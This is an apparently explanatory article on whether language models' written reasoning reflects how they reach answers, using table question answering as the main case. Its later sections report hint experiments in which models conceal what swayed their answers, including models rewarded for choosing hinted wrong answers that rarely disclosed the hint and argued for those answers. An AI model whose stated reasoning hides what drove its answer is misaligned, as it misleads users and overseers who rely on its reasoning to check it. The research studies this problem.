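# Whether a language model's explanation reflects how its answer was produced, with table question answering as the main case

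## What a faithful explanation is

Table question answering is the task of using a table, such as a season of football results or a company's quarterly accounts, to answer a question asked in ordinary language. Most current systems rely at least partly on a language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write answers, explanations and computer code. The simplest systems give the model the table and the question and accept the answer it returns. Others have the model write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and a database program runs the query on the table. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps in words before it answers.

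The reasoning that users often see next to an answer may not describe how the system produced it, though it is natural to read it that way. The answer may have come from a separate call to the model, a vote over many attempts, or computation inside the network that was never written out. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) surveyed 277 papers in *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* and argue that much of the field's work on interpretability produces post-hoc justifications, which are explanations a system writes after the answer is fixed. Tables are a good place to study the problem because a program can carry out many of the steps needed to answer a question about a table, and a person can check them.

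Much of the experimental work uses three datasets of Wikipedia tables. Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, introduced WikiTableQuestions, which has 22,033 questions on 2,108 tables. The answers are short, but many of the questions take some reasoning. One of them, about a table of Olympic host cities, is how many more participants there were in 1900 than in the first year (the answer is 10). *TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) has about 118,000 statements on 16,000 tables. Each statement is labelled "entailed" if the table supports it or "refuted" if the table contradicts it. Checking a statement can take several steps. For example, one refuted statement about an election table gives the number of candidates and then splits it by party, so a system has to check three counts. *FeTaQA* (Nan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) has 10,330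 questions that need answers in full sentences, about nineteen words on average, such as a summary of which ships a German submarine sank or damaged.

A much smaller table is enough to show what can go wrong. It lists a team's six matches:

| Match | Goals for | Goals against | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4,100 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3,850 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 5,200 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2,900 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 4,700 |
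| 6 | 1 | 0 | 3,300 |

An example question is how many matches the team won without conceding a goal. The answer is 3, counting matches 1, 3 and 6. Match 4 is easy to include by mistake because the opponents didn't score, but it was a 0–0 draw. Attendance is irrelevant. The SQL query `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM matches WHERE goals_for > goals_against AND goals_against = 0` gives the answer. A system might show that query, a list of the three matches, or a paragraph of prose. A system's trace consists of the steps it writes or records on the way to its answer, including any queries and intermediate tables.

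### Faithful and plausible

The standard definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be one without being the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that learns from human-written justifications to write one for each decision. This training teaches the component to write convincing justifications, but doesn't tie them to what the rest of the system did. They also imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, worse than one that nobody believes.

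Nobody can therefore establish that an explanation is faithful by reading it and finding it good. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also reject testing faithfulness by whether explanations help people work with the system. Suppose the explanations highlighted random but meaningful words whenever the model was right, and random punctuation whenever it was wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, though the highlighting has no connection to how the model decides.

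Programs loosen this restriction somewhat. If a system answers the match question by running a query, anyone can run the same query and see what it does. But Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. For a table system, this means checking whether the displayed query is always the one that returned the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg also propose judging faithfulness by degree. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it leaves things out, and a determined critic will always find some input where the explanation doesn't match the process. Every explanation would therefore fail a yes-or-no standard. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

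How to measure the degree of faithfulness is less settled. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rely on three assumptions, which they describe but don't endorse. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. All three look doubtful for the match table. A system that first keeps the wins and then drops the matches with goals conceded will give the same answer on every table as one that filters in the opposite order, though their steps differ. Changing match 4 from 0–0 to 1–0 changes the right answer from 3 to 4 with no change in reasoning. And whether a match was a win depends on "goals for" and "goals against" together.

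*From Plausible to Actionable (2026)*, a position paper on the explanations language models give of themselves, adds that a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, which makes "the same predictions" hard to define. These objections weaken the tests but don't refute the definition. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)*, a doctoral thesis, still starts from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition and describes the field as measuring faithfulness through proxies whose results can differ across tasks and models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness (2026)* argues that the definition leaves the practical details open and proposes its own proxy, which is that seeing a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions.

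### Three properties under one name

Papers on tables use "faithful" to mean at least three different things, and a high score on one is weak evidence about the others.

"Faithful" most commonly means supported by the table. Nan and colleagues had five annotators rate answers to 100 FeTaQA questions from 1 to 5, counting an answer as faithful if it was grounded in the table and in the cells marked as relevant. A system that first selects cells and then writes a sentence from them received a 4 or 5 in 23.6% of ratings, compared with 50.4% for a model that writes the sentence directly from the table, with no visible steps. The human-written reference answers reached 95.6%. No model produced those answers, so this measure is far from Jacovi and Goldberg's notion of faithfulness to a model. *RSAT* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) automates much the same check. Its system cites table cells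 for each step it writes, and a second model estimates the probability that the cited values support the text, so a true sentence with the right cells cited will score well however the answer was produced.

Agreement between the steps and the answer is a different property. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) measure how often a model's verdict matches what its own query over the table implies, using test material that includes TabFact. They call this self-consistency a form of faithfulness, but say it does not establish that the model relied on the query. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) likewise test whether the reasoning leads coherently to the answer, and treat this as one condition of faithfulness among others.

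The definition's main requirement is that the steps produced the answer. *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) uses "faithfulness" in this sense. It 
describes a system that breaks a question into small SQL steps and runs them in order, and it credits the system with "100% faithfulness" because the steps exactly produce the answer.

The match table can supply a case of each property without the other two:

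| Trace the user sees | Answer | Where the answer came from | Supported by the table? | Agrees with the answer? | Produced the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The team won matches 1, 3 and 6 without conceding, which makes three." | 4 | The model counted the zeros under "goals against" and wrote nothing down | Yes | No | No |
| "The team won matches 2, 4 and 5 without conceding, which makes three." | 3 | A separate call to the model worked from the table | No | Yes | No |
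| "The team won matches 1, 2, 3 and 6 without conceding." | 5 | A second model saw only this sentence and miscounted | No | No | Yes |

The miscount is plausible. Somov and colleagues point out that a model can write sound steps and still give an answer that conflicts with them, because the result is hard to work out without a tool. If a database did the counting, the answer would have to agree with the steps that produced it. Whether the miscounted case is faithful is partly a matter of taste. The second model worked from the sentence, which omits only the miscount, so the explanation does fairly well if faithfulness is a matter of degree. Han and colleagues would call it unfaithful, because they require both agreement and causal influence.

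"Grounded" is the clearer word for an explanation that the table supports. "Faithful" is best kept for one that describes how the model produced its answer. Neither grounding nor agreement can establish that an explanation is faithful.

### The path and the shortcut

Somov and colleagues express the difference as a small causal diagram, in which X is the input (the table and the question), M is the trace and Y is the answer. If the system works the way its trace suggests, information runs from X to M and from M to Y, so the table shapes the steps and the steps determine the answer. The alternative is a shortcut that runs straight from X to Y and bypasses M. In the case where a separate call supplied the 3, the answer came entirely through the shortcut. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use the same diagram for chain-of-thought reasoning in general, with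 a prompt, a chain of thought and an answer.

One possible shortcut is for a model to recall the answer from its training data and then write a plausible derivation for it. Zhou and colleagues warn that current models may have been trained on WikiTableQuestions and TabFact.

The two routes can also run at once. A language model that has just written a list of matches can usually still read the table when it writes the answer, and may draw on both, which is another reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A faithful trace must also do more than affect the answer, because, as Jia and colleagues note, a chain of thought can be necessary for the answer and still omit information from the prompt that mattered. Suppose the user adds "I think it's 3". The model lists the four matches in which the opponents failed to score, is unsure about match 4, and drops it because of the user's remark.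 The answer depends mostly on the list, but a trace that never mentions the remark would seem complete while omitting the reason the model answered 3 instead of 4.

### Right and wrong answers

An explanation can be faithful whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose a system runs `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM matches WHERE goals_against = 0`, gets 4, and explains that it counted the matches in which the opponents failed to score. The answer is wrong, but the explanation is faithful because it describes exactly how the system reached it. Suppose another system lists matches 1, 3 and 6 and answers 3, but the 3 came from a vote over twenty unseen attempts. The answer is right, and the trace is grounded and agrees with it, but the trace is a false account of how the system produced the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench (2025)*, a benchmark for judging individual chains of thought, likewise counts flawed reasoning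 as faithful if the model actually used it, and correct steps as unfaithful if they played no causal part. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not use an answer key at all, because wrong predictions need explaining too and the key brings in people's ideas of what the model should have done.

Existing measurements fit this separation. Han and colleagues tested twelve openly available reasoning models on seven tasks, including judging claims about tables, and found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between accuracy and faithfulness after controlling for model and task. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) used a quite different measure on mathematics and multi-step questions. They found that unfaithfulness was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions but had no consistent relation to whether the answer was right.

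A system can also follow its stated steps to the right answer when the steps are wrong. Researchers who train systems to translate questions into programs call these "spurious programs". *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (Gupta, Singh and Gardner, 2021) describes them as reaching correct answers for the wrong reasons. They are a persistent problem when training data contain answers but no programs, since any program that produces the right answer then looks like a good one. Chen and colleagues had to train one of their TabFact systems this way, treating every program that gave the right verdict as a positive example. With only two possible verdicts, a bad program will often give the right one by chance. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023) addresses the same problem on WikiTableQuestions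 by comparing what candidate programs return and discarding the outliers.

The match table also has a spurious program, which counts the matches in which the team scored at least twice and returns 3, from matches 1, 3 and 5. A system that runs this query and shows it has faithfully explained a correct answer, and a reader can see that the query does not fit the question. If the system runs the query but shows a list of matches 1, 3 and 6, the reader cannot see the problem until the data change. For example, if match 5 had ended 1–1, the correct count would still be 3, but the query would return 2.

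## Which part of a table question answering system computes the answer

A table question answering system has up to three jobs: planning the steps, carrying them out on the table, and turning the last result into an answer. In some systems a program does this last job, called the final-answer step, and anyone can rerun the program to see how it gets the answer. In others a language model does it, which makes it a black-box step, meaning people can see the result but can't inspect how the model produced it.

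The designs that later systems followed date from 2022 to 2024. The previous section covered the three simplest: asking the model directly for an answer (end-to-end prompting), chain-of-thought, and having the model write a single SQL query for the whole question (text-to-SQL).

Four systems combine models and programs in more elaborate ways. *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages* (Cheng, Xie et al., 2022) introduces Binder, which lets a running program call a language model. *Large Language Models are Versatile Decomposers* (Ye, Hui et al., 2023) introduces DATER, which cuts the table down and splits the question into smaller ones. *Chain-of-Table* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) edits the table one operation at a time. In *TART* (Lu, Pan et al., 2024), a model writes small Python functions and a plan for calling them.

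| System | Who plans | Who changes the table | Who gives the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end prompting | No visible plan | Nobody | Language model |
| Chain-of-thought | Language model, in words | Nobody | Language model |
| Text-to-SQL | Language model, as one query | Database | Database |
| Binder | Language model, as a program | Program, with some values from a language model | Program, then a vote |
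| DATER | Fixed procedure, with sub-questions from a language model | Language model picks rows and columns; database works out numbers | Language model, with voting |
| Chain-of-Table | Language model, one operation at a time | Program, using row numbers and values from a language model | Language model |
| TART | Language model, as a list of function calls | Language model cleans it; program does the rest | Program, or chain-of-thought if the program won't run |

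Nguyen and colleagues made a similar classification, but they list a program as the part that transforms the table in both DATER and Chain-of-Table. A program does delete the unwanted rows in those systems, but a language model selects which rows to delete, and the trace doesn't show why.

Text-to-SQL has the simplest relation between steps and answer. The model's reasons for writing a particular query remain hidden, but no step after the query can change the answer. But one query often isn't enough. *Accurate Table Question Answering with Accessible LLMs* (2026) points out that the right code for a complex question often depends on what the table contains, so a system may need to look at the data several times.

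### How Chain-of-Table reaches an answer

Chain-of-Table was designed to examine a table several times, and it records each operation it performs and the table that results. The five possible operations are adding a column, selecting rows, selecting columns, sorting the rows, and grouping the rows by the values in a column and counting each group.

In each round, the system first calls the model with the current table, the question and the operations so far. The model writes a plan of all the remaining operations, but the system keeps only the first, because the tables that the later ones would act on don't exist yet. A second call supplies the arguments, such as row numbers or a column name, and a program then applies the operation. The rounds continue until the model writes an end marker. In one more call, the model reads the last table and gives the answer. By Wang and colleagues' count,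 this takes at most 25 model outputs per question on WikiTableQuestions. When they ran the system with PaLM 2, a Google model, about nine in ten of the questions that used any operations used two to four of them.

The program does more of the work for some operations than for others. To group or sort, the model only names a column (and, for sorting, a direction), and the program does the rest. To select rows, the model lists their numbers, so a reader sees `f_select_row(row 1, row 3)` but no condition like `WHERE goals_against = 0` that would explain the choice. To add a column, the model writes every value itself. In one example from the prompt, it reads "Olga Tereshkova (KAZ)" and writes "KAZ" in a new column for the athlete's country. No operation adds, subtracts or averages numbers, so the model must do any such arithmetic itself, either while filling in a new column or in the last call.

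The input to the last model call matters most for faithfulness, because it limits how far the model can bypass the earlier steps. Wang and colleagues include only the final table and the question. The model can't read a row or column that an earlier step removed, though it might remember the original table from its training data. It can still use the remaining table in any way to produce its answer.

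Wang and colleagues print a sample of this call for WikiTableQuestions, in which the model still has to do some of the computation. The prompt contains one worked example, which has a nine-row table of airline passengers and asks how many more flew to Los Angeles than to Saskatoon. The example gives the answer, 12,467, without showing the subtraction (14,749 minus 2,282), so it prompts the model to calculate without writing out the steps. The new question asks which country had the most cyclists in a top ten. The model receives the ten rows, followed by the number of cyclists from each country: Italy 3, Spain 3, Russia 2, France 2. It answers "Italy", although the counts show Italy tied with Spain. The model can also ignore the program's counts and count again itself, because the prompt still includes the original rows.

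Some evidence suggests that the last call uses the steps. When Wang and colleagues removed the grouping operation, accuracy on WikiTableQuestions fell from 67.31% to 61.88%, the largest drop for any of the five operations on that dataset. The program's counts therefore help on average, but this result doesn't show whether the model used the count for a particular question.

### A plan that gives 4 and an answer of 3

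The match table from the previous section shows how the steps and the answer can come apart. The question is how many matches the team won without conceding a goal. Suppose the plan is to keep the rows with 0 goals against and then count them. The plan is wrong, because it keeps the 0–0 draw in match 4. Chain-of-Table could carry it out by selecting rows 1, 3, 4 and 6, dropping the attendance column and grouping by goals against. The last call would then receive the question and this:

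| Match | Goals for | Goals against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |

| Goals against | Count |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |

The model answers 3, which is right, but the displayed steps do not produce that answer. The model may have noticed that match 4 wasn't a win and left it out, but the call returns only the answer, so there is no record of any correction.

A reader who already knows that the answer is 3 may conclude that the plan works and use it on a season with more goalless draws. Another who recounts the rows will get 4 and won't know whether the plan or the answer is wrong.

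The correction was possible only because the table still had the "goals for" column. If an earlier step had kept only the match numbers and the goals against, the last call's input would not have distinguished the draw from the wins, and an answer of 3 would have been a lucky guess or recalled from memory. The steps limit the answer by removing data from the table, but the model doesn't have to accept what they compute.

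Nguyen and colleagues found a real case like this one. Chain-of-Table had to check the true statement that the Kentucky Wildcats, an American football team, kept their opponents scoreless in four games of the 1947 season. It selected five games, including a 20–7 win in which the opponents scored, then dropped some columns and sorted the rows. A reader who counts the rows in the last table gets five and would expect the verdict "false", but Nguyen and colleagues report that the system answered correctly. The model presumably counted the four zeros in the last table, but the trace contains no counting step.

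*ProgramTab* (2026) still uses this arrangement. It runs a SQL query, then has a model read the query, its result and the question and write the answer. The prompt instructs the model to choose only from what the query returned. But in one of its worked examples, the same Los Angeles and Saskatoon question, the query returns the two passenger numbers and the model answers with their difference, which the query did not return. *ProgramTab* does improve on Chain-of-Table by having the model write a sentence or two before answering, so a reader can at least see which numbers it picked out.

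### Model calls before the last step

DATER also ends with a model call, but it adds query results to that call's input. A model first picks the rows and columns that seem relevant, which cuts the average WikiTableQuestions table from 164 cells to 56. The model then writes short statements with blanks where the numbers should go and translates each one into SQL. A database runs the queries, and the results fill the blanks. A final model call reads the smaller table and the completed statements and answers the question.

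Ye and colleagues added the blanks because a model tends to invent numbers when it breaks down a question in ordinary chain-of-thought. One of their examples is a question about the total number of listings from Barrington, Farmington and Rochester. With plain chain-of-thought, Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, wrote 1+1+1=3. In DATER, the database returned 1, 1 and 3, and the model answered 5. The three counts are reliable because a program produced them, but the model still did the addition.

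On the Wildcats statement, DATER selected the same five games as Chain-of-Table. It also produced the completed statement that the team kept its opponents scoreless in 4 games, and its verdict was "true". The model could have based that verdict on the completed statement, on the four zeros in the smaller table, or on both. When Ye and colleagues removed the part of DATER that produces completed statements, accuracy on WikiTableQuestions fell from 65.9% to 61.4%, so the model can evidently answer many questions in its final call from the smaller table alone.

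Binder moves the model calls to an earlier point. A program gives the answer, but some of the values it works on come from a model. For a question about the best-selling shirt made in North America, the table lists only countries. Binder's program therefore includes the call `f("North America?"; Made_in)`, and a model fills a new column with yes or no for each row. Ordinary SQL then does the filtering and sorting. A Binder program for the match question could be:

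`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM matches WHERE f("Won without conceding?"; goals_for, goals_against) = 'yes'`

If the model marks matches 1, 3 and 6 with "yes", the program must return a count of 3. A reader can check each mark against that match's score, but can't see how the model decided on it. The marks are easier to check than a hidden correction at the end because each one concerns a single row.

The more of the question a program passes to a language model in a call, the less the program explains. Cheng and colleagues note that a call can contain the entire question and the entire table, which makes the program equivalent to end-to-end prompting. Such a program would still return the answer and could still be run again, but it would explain almost nothing. The fact that a program gives the final answer is therefore weak evidence of a faithful explanation unless we also know what the program passes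 to the model.

The calls can also cause errors. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 of Binder's errors on WikiTableQuestions and found 15 in which the program was correct but running it gave the wrong result.

### Votes the reader does not see

DATER and Binder both use self-consistency, sampling many outputs from the model and keeping the most common answer. Wang and colleagues counted 100 samples for each DATER question: 40 for cutting down the table, 20 for the statements with blanks, 20 for the SQL and 20 for the final answer. The explanation shown to a reader has one smaller table, one set of completed statements and one answer.

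Binder generates 20 programs for each WikiTableQuestions question and 50 for each TabFact statement, then chooses the answer by a weighted vote. On WikiTableQuestions, a program that calls a model gets ten votes and a plain SQL program gets one. Cheng and colleagues chose these weights because the model writes plain SQL more readily. Suppose that 18 of the 20 programs for the match question are plain SQL, make the usual mistake and return 4, while the other two call a model and return 3. The answer 3 wins by 20 votes to 18.

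On TabFact, each program that returns "entailed" gets four votes and each that returns "refuted" gets one. The reasoning is that a small error in a program for a complicated statement usually makes the result "refuted", so "entailed" is better evidence. If the other 39 of 50 programs return "refuted", 11 that return "entailed" are enough to make the verdict "entailed", by 44 votes to 39.

If the system displays one of the 18 programs that returned 4, the explanation contradicts the answer. If it displays one of the two that returned 3, running the program gives the answer, but the explanation leaves out why the system chose 3 over 4. Leaving out the vote matters little when all the programs agree. In a close vote, however, the weights may have decided the answer, and the winning program doesn't show them.

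Chain-of-Table doesn't vote on its final answer, which Wang and colleagues present as more efficient. Skipping the vote also makes the trace a more complete account of the run. But their settings list eight samples each time the model selects rows or columns, so the selection in the trace is one of several that the model proposed.

### Explanations from a separate writer

In the systems above, the trace consists mostly of things the system used to reach the answer. TART adds a model used only to write explanations. One model cleans up the table, for instance by removing currency signs, and a second writes the Python functions and the plan. A program runs the plan to get the answer. A third model takes the functions and the plan and writes an explanation for people who don't read code, with the function calls included in the text.

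Lu and colleagues report that this third model has no direct effect on accuracy, as expected if the answer doesn't depend on it. The explanation can therefore be wrong without making the answer wrong. Suppose the plan keeps the matches with no goals against and at least one goal for, and returns 3. If the writer describes this as "keep the matches where the opponents didn't score", a reader following the words will again get 4. This time the writer has misdescribed steps that were correct. Because TART leaves the function calls in the text, a careful reader could catch the mistake.

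When a plan won't run, TART falls back on ordinary chain-of-thought to get its answer, so an explanation based on the plan describes a procedure that never finished. Even with the best combination of models that Lu and colleagues tried, only 76.8% of plans ran, averaged over five datasets. The figure was 94.1% for arithmetic word problems with small tables and 62.4% for claims from scientific papers.

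The simplest separate explanation is a post-hoc one, in which the system asks the model to justify an answer it has already given. Nguyen and colleagues did this with the Wildcats statement. The model gave the verdict "true", then went through all ten games in order, marked each as scoreless or not, and arrived at four. Every line is correct and the total supports the verdict, so the explanation is grounded and agrees with the answer. But because the verdict came first, the text can't show whether the model did something similar internally before it answered or found the evidence only when it had to write an explanation.

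### Why designers keep the model involved

Programs make clear explanations, but some systems also use a language model to help produce the answer, mainly because real tables are messy. A cell may hold a cyclist's name and nationality together, or a team's name and its score. A question may also depend on something the table leaves out, such as which countries are in North America. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier annotation project in which people could not write SQL for about 20% of WikiTableQuestions questions. On those questions, Binder got 41.3% right and plain SQL got 31.2%.

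The 31.2% overstates how well SQL handles these questions. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 that both methods answered correctly and found that 33% of the SQL programs had reached the right answer by accident, compared with 12% of Binder's. These are the spurious programs described earlier, which are faithful explanations of the answer but use an unsound method. Allowing a model call can therefore make a program less transparent but closer to what the question means.

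Accuracy also favours the mixed designs over a single query, at least with the models of that period. With PaLM 2, Wang and colleagues measured:

| Method | WikiTableQuestions | TabFact |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL | 52.42% | 68.37% |
| End-to-end prompting | 60.59% | 77.92% |
| Chain-of-Table | 67.31% | 86.61% |

Current models write much better SQL, so these gaps may not hold today. The comparison is also with a single query, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' system, Plan-of-SQLs, runs a series of small ones.

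In the match example, if a program had done the final count, the system would have given the wrong answer, 4, with a faithful explanation. The language model at the end corrected the answer but made the explanation false. A designer who cares most about accuracy will accept that trade. For an auditor who has to approve the method, or a user who wants to apply it to next year's table, the wrong answer with a faithful explanation may be more useful, because it shows what needs fixing. A model at the end can also miscount a table that the earlier steps got right. Wang and colleagues included the grouping operation because language models are poor at counting.

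A trace can be accurate about part of an answer without accounting for all of it. Chain-of-Table's last table shows which cells the final model call received, so a reader can rule out any explanation that relies on a deleted row, unless the model had memorized that row. DATER's completed statements contain numbers that a database computed, and anyone can check whether each query fits its statement.

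Binder's programs are useful even when they fail. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a question about the first game that Kansas State won by at least ten points. End-to-end prompting gave the wrong answer, 1967, with no clue to the mistake. Binder returned nothing, but its program showed why. It looked for cells containing only "kansas state", and the cells also held other text.

Of the traces written before the answer, chain-of-thought gives the weakest guarantee of how the answer was produced. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a model subtracts 263 from 281, writes 17 instead of 18, and answers 17. The matching error suggests that the answer came from the written subtraction, but the model could also have arrived at 17 first and written the subtraction to fit. The order of the text establishes only that the written steps were available to the model when it gave its answer.

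## Evidence that written reasoning can differ from the computation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's output. A reader sees the tokens but not the arithmetic.

The model still has the question and the table in its input when it generates the answer, so it might not use the steps it has written. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that reasoning written before an answer does not necessarily cause that answer.

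Models often need the written steps. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in. On an easy problem, such as counting three matches in a six-row table, one pass through the layers may be enough, which makes the written steps optional.

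OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its Astra model, gives an extreme example. OpenAI asked Astra which official had the nickname "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else while it reasoned. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and dust in the air, then gave the right answer. That text is plainly not an explanation, but a trace that stays on the subject and contributes just as little to the answer is much harder to spot.

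### Hint tests

Turpin and colleagues (2023) devised the best-known way to catch such a trace. They added features to prompts that pushed a model towards a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, and found that these changed the answers without appearing in the written reasoning. The test is easy to follow on the match table, where the question is how many matches the team won without conceding:

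1. Ask the plain question and record the answer, say 3.
2. Choose a different answer, say 4, and ask again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is 4."
3. Keep the case only if the model's answer moves to 4.
4. Read the new trace and check whether it acknowledges the professor.

The score is the share of the kept cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint. A trace that reads "the opponents failed to score in matches 1, 3, 4 and 6, which makes four" does not mention it. Since the hint is the only change to the prompt, a switch to the hinted answer is good evidence that the hint mattered, although random variation between runs may account for some switches.

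In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the test on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. Some hints were innocuous, like the professor's opinion. Others should have made a model wary, such as a line stating that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, followed by the answer. For these hints, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

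Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model which relied more on its reasoning would also disclose more in it. The rate of disclosure rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and 20% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often argued for the wrong answer instead.

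In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on a much wider range of models. He gave 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA to 12 open-weight reasoning models, once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer, for 41,832 runs in all. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference to it.

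The results depend heavily on how the traces are judged. Young scored the same cases in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor said" and accepted any match, then three models voted on the remaining traces.

| How the hint presents the wrong answer | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrase search and vote |
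|---|---|---|
| As the model's own answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| As the view of a Stanford professor | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| In tags that look like an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| As the answer the grading system expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| As the result of unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

(The sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the first position, changed too few answers to compare.) The gap is widest in the professor's row, where almost every trace mentions his opinion but only about half rely on it by the stricter judgement. The rest presumably mention it and then present the answer as independently reached. The judge is also a language model, so its verdict on what a trace relies on is an interpretation of the text.

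The disagreement between judges also makes rates hard to compare across studies. Young's acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek R1 is 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's 39%. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Neither rate is a fixed property of R1, but even the higher one means that about a quarter of the traces left out a hint that had changed the answer.

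OpenAI used a related test on Astra in 2026. It changed something in the prompt, and a second model judged from Astra's reasoning whether the change had influenced the answer. Across all the tests, which also covered other behaviour, Astra's reasoning gave the second model less information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The gap was much smaller with longer traces, but some of it remained on health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning gave a rationale that appeared independent of it. However, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a test of the reasoning alone would understate how much Astra disclosed.

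These experiments are contrived, as Anthropic acknowledges, and they use multiple-choice questions, not tables. But some of the hints resemble ordinary use. When a user asks a follow-up question about a table, for example, the model's earlier answer is still in the conversation. The models Young tested acknowledged the hint about an earlier answer least often, by the stricter judgement.

### Opposite questions with the same answer

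Most real questions contain no planted hint, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?", choosing X and Y so that the correct answer to exactly one of the questions was yes.

One pair of questions compares the Ajay River, in India, with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. The same reasoning gives yes to the reversed question, but the model instead wrote that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense, and answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it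 answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the reverse. Either argument might seem plausible alone, but a model that was following the rule about hemispheres would have applied it both times.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, asking each question ten times. Because models make random mistakes, the researchers called a pair unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two orders. The model also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5% across the group of similar questions. Finally, the correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that lean. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini met the conditions on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 0.04% (two pairs) when it reasoned at length before answering.

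The low figures are consistent with the hint tests, which count only cases in which something has already swayed the answer. These percentages are shares of all pairs, including the many that the model gets right both times. The method also detects only one kind of hidden influence, a bias towards answering yes or no. A rate of 0.04% is therefore encouraging about that bias, but it is little evidence of how often Claude's traces are faithful in general.

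Arcuschin and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the contradictions arise because a change in wording leads the model to recall different facts, such as another release date for the same film. Its written reasoning might then accurately describe how it reached each answer. Two observations count against this explanation. The models sometimes kept the same facts for one version of a question and altered them for the other, in whichever way supported the answer. Measurements of the models' internal activity also partly revealed, before the reasoning began, which answer they leaned toward. Arcuschin and colleagues still call the evidence preliminary and say they have not established cause and effect.

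A table would make a cleaner test. Suppose a model is given a table of match attendances and asked whether match 1 drew a bigger crowd than match 5, and then whether match 5 drew a bigger crowd than match 1. Contradictory answers would be hard to attribute to faulty recall, because both figures are in the table.

### Adding 36 and 59

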